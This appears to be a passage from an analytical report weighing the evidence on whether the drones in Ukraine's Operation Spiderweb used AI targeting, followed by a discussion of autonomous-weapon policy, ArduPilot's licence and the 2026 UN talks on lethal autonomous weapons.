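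Byrne's *Operation Spiderweb: Ukraine's Deep-Strike Drone Offensive*, written for the private intelligence company Grey Dynamics, makes the strongest claim that the drones used AI. In the summary, Byrne rates it "highly likely" that Ukraine had built basic AI targeting into its drones, but in the detailed judgement only "likely". Byrne thought one drone's movements looked more like the result of machine decisions than human ones. The drone seemed to hesitate and hover, which Byrne took as a sign that a slow onboard processor needed time to calculate.

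Link delay would also make a pilot hover the drone, so the movement alone does not show whether delay or recognition software was the cause. Delay is more likely, because any connection from Ukraine to Siberia has some, while the recognition software is only a conjecture.

Byrne's other arguments are weaker. Since there were probably no drone operators near the bases, Byrne concluded that the drones must have followed preset routes or guided themselves. This overlooks pilots in Ukraine controlling the drones through the mobile network. Byrne also thought the drones resembled DJI Mavics, a common type of camera drone, and gave the Tu-22 the NATO name of the Tu-160. The assessment used information only up to 2 June, and the SBU published its statement about AI on 4 June. Byrne nevertheless wrote that the SBU had announced that AI had identified weaknesses in the targets. The SBU's statement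 contains no such claim, and Byrne may have mistaken press reports about the museum for an SBU announcement.

Weaver found no evidence for the claim that the drones were fully autonomous. This carries some weight because Weaver develops autonomous drones commercially and has no obvious reason to play down what they can do. Weaver thought that the hardware the SBU probably used could support full autonomy, and that Ukraine's next attack might be fully autonomous. But Weaver thought this attack did not look fully autonomous, because the launches were staggered and the drones were quadcopters that flew slowly.

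Another argument that the drones used AI is based on their model. Mezha's *Osa FPV drones used to strike Russian aircraft*, which follows the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, says that First Contact had been developing and testing drones with AI since early 2024. It also says that the drones in the attack had "elements of artificial intelligence" that let them identify critical parts of the aircraft, and that they were therefore probably Osas. Euromaidan Press' *Meet First Contact's Osa*, reporting the same analysis, calls the Osa "AI-capable". This reasoning risks being circular, because reports of AI help to identify the drone as an Osa, and the Osa's abilities then seem to confirm those reports. The drones have since turned out to be Osas, but a drone that can run AI software doesn't necessarily run it on every mission.

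### Later accounts from the manufacturer and a pilot

The people closest to the operation have since talked mainly about pilots. SBU head Vasyl Maliuk described the drones in some detail in the interview the agency wrote up, but did not mention AI. The SBU's later commemorative page on the operation does not mention it either.

Borovyk gave the fullest technical account in an interview with NV for the first anniversary, in June 2026. The SBU had originally told First Contact to prepare for an attack in Moscow. The company spent a year on a special version of its drone, the "Osa LTE", and trained SBU pilots to fly it out of narrow windows and between buildings. The drone connected through Russian SIM cards, and Borovyk called it "a flying cellphone with propellers and a warhead". His description is the most direct evidence so far that each drone had its own mobile connection. It also suggests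 that the SBU planned for hand-flown attacks from the beginning, since the agency would hardly have put so much effort into pilots and their communications if the drones were meant to find their targets alone.

Borovyk's account also has problems. He sells drones, and he said he believed that 117 drones had hit their targets, which the satellite images and footage don't support. He also said that at the time of the operation communications did not yet "fully" allow control from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. He was explaining why First Contact could not yet offer small launch boxes for everyday use at the front, so the remark doesn't contradict his description of Spiderweb, but it suggests that the connection was fragile. If so, a preset route would have been a sensible backup.

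A pilot from the SBU's Alpha unit described the attack in September 2026, when a Ukrainian company released a drone simulator mission based on it. According to InternetUA's *В Ukrainian Fight Drone Simulator з'явилася місія, що відтворює операцію "Павутина"* (2026), he said that the pilots did not know their targets until the last moment, that some things went wrong, and that the final outcome depended entirely on the pilots' skill. The quotes come from a press release for the game, so the company had a commercial reason to emphasize skill. They are still the only description so far from someone who flew in the attack, and they make it unlikely that software did the aiming.

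The main report suggesting otherwise appeared in the Financial Times in June 2025. The headline of a Ukrainian summary by Kovalenko for NewsOboz (2025) says that Ukrainian AI drones were hitting Russian targets "without a pilot", and the summary credits the SBU and developers with revealing the technology. The headline is about Ukraine's AI drones in general and doesn't mention Spiderweb, so it is not evidence that the drones used on 1 June attacked without pilots.

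### How well each claim holds up

Some drones probably continued along a preset route after losing their signal, but there is no good evidence that this required AI. The SBU said some did, the software on the drones could do it, and a recording of a pilot's screen showed waypoints. But no outsider has identified a flight in which it happened, and the SBU has not said how many drones were affected or whether any then hit an aircraft.

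Lock-on is plausible but unconfirmed. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes how a drone with lock-on stores an image of its target and can keep homing in on it after losing contact with its operator, though it still relies on a person to tell targets apart. A video in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* shows that other Ukrainian FPV drones already had this ability. Borovyk also told Espreso that the Osa had "tracking systems" and "targeting systems". Lock-on would have been useful in this attack because link delay doesn't affect a drone that steers itself over the last few metres. But lock-on would also have let the pilots send the drones in fast, whereas the published flights end slowly. If the SBU used lock-on, it probably did so in flights it hasn't shown.

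There is much less support for target recognition. It rests on the museum story, which no named official has confirmed, and on inferences from marked photographs and accurate hits, which skilled piloting would explain equally well. The SBU could have had recognition software that only advised its pilots, and the footage might look the same either way. Nobody can currently rule this out, but that is a much weaker claim than CSIS's "likely".

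The evidence is against the claim that the drones chose and attacked their targets without pilots, at least for the attack as a whole. The SBU described manual control alongside AI, and both the manufacturer and a participant describe pilots flying the drones. A single drone could still have hit a bomber after losing contact with its pilot, without recognising the aircraft. A Tu-95MS has a wingspan of about 50 m, and satellite navigation is normally accurate to within several metres, so a drone sent to the bomber's parking place could have hit it if nobody was jamming the signal and the bomber hadn't moved. A person would have chosen that target in advance, so even this drone would not have been an autonomous weapon.

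## The debate over cheap autonomous weapons

News reports put the price of each Spiderweb drone at $600 to $2,000, so the 117 that flew cost between about $70,000 and $234,000. The SBU claims to have done $7 billion of damage, which is 30,000 to 100,000 times as much. A source gave the BBC a lower estimate of $2 billion, which is still more than 8,500 times the price of the drones.

These ratios leave out most of what the SBU paid for over about 18 months, including agents, trucks, pilot training and a special version of the drone. None of those costs is public. If the whole operation cost $20 million, which is only a guess, the drones would account for about 1% of the total, and $2 billion of damage would still be a hundred times the cost. The attack was probably cheap for the damage it did, but the price of a drone isn't enough to work out what another such attack would cost.

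The SBU also had surprise on its side, but Russia would expect a second attack by the same method. Surprise mattered because Russia's layered air defences were stopping more of the large fixed-wing drones that Ukraine launches from its own territory, Ukrainian military sources told Borsari, who wrote CEPA's analysis. Smuggling the drones to the airfields avoided most of those defences, and it meant the drones didn't need the range and speed that make a cruise missile expensive.

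### "Precise mass"

The attack confirmed that war has entered an era of "precise mass", Horowitz writes in *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Once, only the most advanced states could strike precisely at long range, using weapons such as the Tomahawk cruise missile, which costs millions of dollars per shot. The 117 Spiderweb drones together cost less than one Tomahawk. Horowitz argues that AI and autonomous weapons, precision guidance and commercial manufacturing have put cheap precision strikes within reach of "almost any state or militant group".

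Horowitz cites other evidence besides Spiderweb. Short-range attack drones, including FPVs, cause up to 80% of the casualties along the front in Ukraine, and the US Navy has spent billions of dollars defending itself and merchant ships against cheap weapons used by Yemen's Houthis. Horowitz also cites the unconfirmed museum story, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a pilot watching live video can also guide a drone precisely.

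CEPA draws a different lesson, that success "hinged not on cutting-edge hardware, but on planning, creativity, and deception". Horowitz partly allows for this, noting that outsiders don't know how far Ukraine exploited particular weaknesses in Russian security. Ukraine used deception to get the trucks into place, and could then inflict the damage at low cost because the drones were cheap. The remaining disagreement is over how much deception an imitator would need.

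An imitator attacking a distant enemy state would need a great deal, but a militant group attacking in the country where its members already live would have no border to cross and probably no need for a front company. The claim that "almost any militant group" could carry out such an attack is therefore exaggerated for simultaneous attacks on several airbases thousands of kilometres apart, but believable for a single attack on a poorly guarded site.

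Autonomy would remove the need for a trained pilot for every drone and for a connection to that pilot, but somebody would still have to bring the drones within range. Jamming the pilot's signal or switching off the local mobile network would do little against drones that don't rely on either. Horowitz recommends building shelters, spreading aircraft out and buying cheaper weapons against drones, which all help against both piloted and autonomous drones.

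### AI drones in the war, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Weaver thought Ukraine's next attack might need no pilots and estimated that the electronics for full autonomy would cost about $200 per drone, or about $23,400 for 117 drones. That month, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. Both could be right, since cheap electronics don't guarantee software that works in combat.

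CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that sensors failed in bad weather and that the software had trouble following fast or camouflaged targets. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and its figures run to 2024. CSIS concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi using only unmanned vehicles and drones, but people operated all of them remotely.

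Partial autonomy was already useful. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation, which includes steering the last stretch to the target, raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. If each attempt independently has the same chance of success *p*, a unit needs 1/*p* drones on average for one success, or five to ten drones at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones. This roughly matches CSIS's own figures of eight or nine drones per target without the technology and one or two with it.

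These numbers are rough. CSIS calls the improvement three- to fourfold, which fits a starting rate of 20%, but a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold. Some interviewees make such systems and so have a reason to praise them. CSIS also says that precision is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", not on a chosen point. The SBU wanted its drones to hit particular parts of a bomber, so the technology would have suited Spiderweb less well than the hit rates suggest.

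AI-enhanced drones were also still rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them that year, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built.

Meanwhile, both armies have widely adopted fibre-optic drones as another answer to jamming. Each drone unspools a thin glass cable that carries the picture to the pilot and commands back. Radio jamming can't disrupt this connection, and a person stays in control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range, and no cable would have reached from the SBU's pilots to Siberia. At the front, though, these drones weaken the argument that jamming leaves an army no choice but autonomy.

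Russia is also working on autonomous drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, whose main feature was a claimed ability to search for and choose targets using AI. The claim is poor evidence of how well the drone works, and the description came from Russia's enemy.

By November 2026, drones that choose their own targets were apparently in use but not common. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists who say such drones have struck a few times in conflict zones, and adds that they have not been widely rolled out. Governments are preparing for a widespread rollout. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

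Autonomous weapons have existed for decades. The American Phalanx gun, which detects and shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service in 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) explains that the Israeli Harpy drone searches an area for radar signals and attacks any that match its library of hostile radars. Weaver predicted a much cheaper weapon that would find its targets by camera, and could therefore attack things that don't emit radar signals.

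### Can anyone restrict the software?

The attack astonished ArduPilot's founders. Chris Anderson recalled launching the program from a basement 18 years earlier. Jason Short wrote that he had never imagined such an outcome and had only wanted to make flying robots.

ArduPilot's code of conduct commits its developers not to knowingly support or facilitate the weaponisation of systems that use the software, but these rules don't bind people who download it. ArduPilot's licence, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone run and modify the program for any purpose and forbids distributors to add further restrictions. Even if every copyright holder agreed to a new licence that banned military use, people could keep using the copies they already have, and a security service at war would be unlikely to obey the ban.

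Governments can restrict parts more easily than code, but even restrictions on parts have had limited success. China has banned the sale of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine, CSIS reports, but Ukraine still built nearly 2 million drones in 2024. For the AI, Ukrainian engineers start from open-source image-recognition software and train small models on small collections of pictures, so that they run on cheap chips. Companies encrypt the finished software because an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks. Encryption may protect a model trained on battlefield footage, but others could still use the free tools to train their own.

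A group that wanted to copy Spiderweb wouldn't need AI, so restrictions on targeting software would not have helped prevent the attack of 1 June and would do little against a piloted imitation. They matter for the attack Weaver predicted, in which a small group without skilled pilots could launch many drones at once. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

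### The case for rules and the case for autonomy

Rebecca Gordon called for limits in her August 2026 Intercept article, *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*. That month, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, made a detailed legal case in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It called for a binding treaty banning autonomous weapons aimed at people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces would adopt them and that armed groups would acquire or modify them, including for terrorism.

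Ukraine wants autonomous weapons partly because Russia has far more soldiers. Ukrainian officers and manufacturers told CSIS that they want to replace people in direct combat with unmanned systems, which CSIS calls "an existential necessity" for the Ukrainian forces. Drone pilots also get tired, skilled ones are scarce, and jamming cuts them off from their drones. A ban that Ukraine obeyed and Russia ignored would hurt Ukraine, because it has fewer soldiers.

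The two positions overlap, because the Ukrainian forces also told CSIS that people should keep the decision to attack. They differ over what happens when the signal fails. If the pilot has already picked a target, lock-on can finish the attack and a person has still made the choice. If the signal fails earlier, the drone must either abandon its mission or select a target itself. Heavier jamming makes this second case more common and increases what an army gains by letting the software choose.

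### The UN talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In early September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work on possible rules. The text defines autonomous weapons, affirms that lawful use requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that can't comply with the law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version dropped references to ethics and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and explainable. By then 76 states supported negotiating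 a binding treaty, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the membership but not a consensus.

The members met in November to decide what to do with the text. Seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations. Stanciuc reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for a group that wants a treaty, describes how the draft changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

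The members agreed to work on an instrument until 2028 without settling whether it will be binding. In September, Russia's delegate had said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc.

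### Which drones would the rules cover?

The experts' text is still the best guide to what a future agreement might cover. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This definition included weapons even if a person had set the parameters of their targets beforehand. Sari notes that by June 2026 the experts had added an exception for attacks in which the people responsible determine "the specific target or group of targets".

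The table applies that definition to the designs that reports about Spiderweb failed to distinguish. It follows Sari's analysis, under which the definition covers weapons that search for members of a category but excludes missiles that fly to preset coordinates or home in on a chosen target.

| Design | What the software does | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Preset route | Flies to coordinates that a person entered | No |
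| Lock-on | Follows the object that a person chose | No |
| Target recognition with a pilot's approval | Suggests a target and waits | No, if it can't attack without approval |
| Target recognition without approval | Finds an object of a given type and attacks it | Yes |

Two kinds of drone are harder to classify. The first has recognition software on board but flies with it switched off. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the experts' chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in September that the test is what a system "is capable of", not what it was designed for. By that test the drone looks like an autonomous weapon. But the exception depends on who chose the target in a particular attack, and here a person did. Inspecting the drone wouldn't settle the matter, because a software update could add or remove the ability.

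The second is a drone that chooses within a group. In den Bosch said that a "specific group" means one the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, not a category the weapon searches for. A drone ordered to attack any Tu-95MS it finds would therefore be covered. A drone left to choose among six bombers that planners had picked out in that morning's satellite picture would arguably fall under the exception, although the software might do exactly the same thing in both attacks.

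Being covered would not make a weapon illegal. The GGE on LAWS draft from December 2025 called for states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and to ensure that a weapon can be switched off or can disable itself. A Spiderweb drone that recognised bombers without a pilot could have met most of those conditions, because it would have been limited to one type of target and one airfield, with a 15-minute battery and a single warhead.

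### Parked bombers and harder targets

Bombers parked at an airbase are about the easiest target for an autonomous weapon. A Tu-95MS is huge, looks like few other aircraft, and stands still in a place that planners can photograph from space. Lawyers also class it as a military objective by nature, meaning that it is military however it is being used at the time. The ICRC considers attacks on such objects, which it says include tanks, warships and military radars, much less likely to hit something that the law protects.

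Most vehicles can't be identified as lawful targets by appearance alone. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus looks the same throughout, so even perfect recognition of buses wouldn't show whether an attack was lawful. The problem is worse with people, because a soldier who surrenders gains protection through behaviour that a camera may miss or software may misread. Even if software could reliably find a Tu-95MS at Olenya, that wouldn't be evidence that similar software could distinguish fighters from civilians.

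An operation can endanger civilians even when its targets are easy to recognize. Better target recognition would not have saved the driver who died on the way to Ukrainka. Whether or not a person steers the drones, attacking the bombers also carries a risk of escalation that attacking a tank does not, because the bombers have a nuclear role.

The ICRC has proposed legal rules that would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature and ban their use against people. An attack like Spiderweb carried out without pilots could satisfy both rules, but a front-line drone that found and attacked infantry on its own would break them. The experts' earlier drafts included the first rule, but they had removed it by August 2026, and their text did not ban targeting people.
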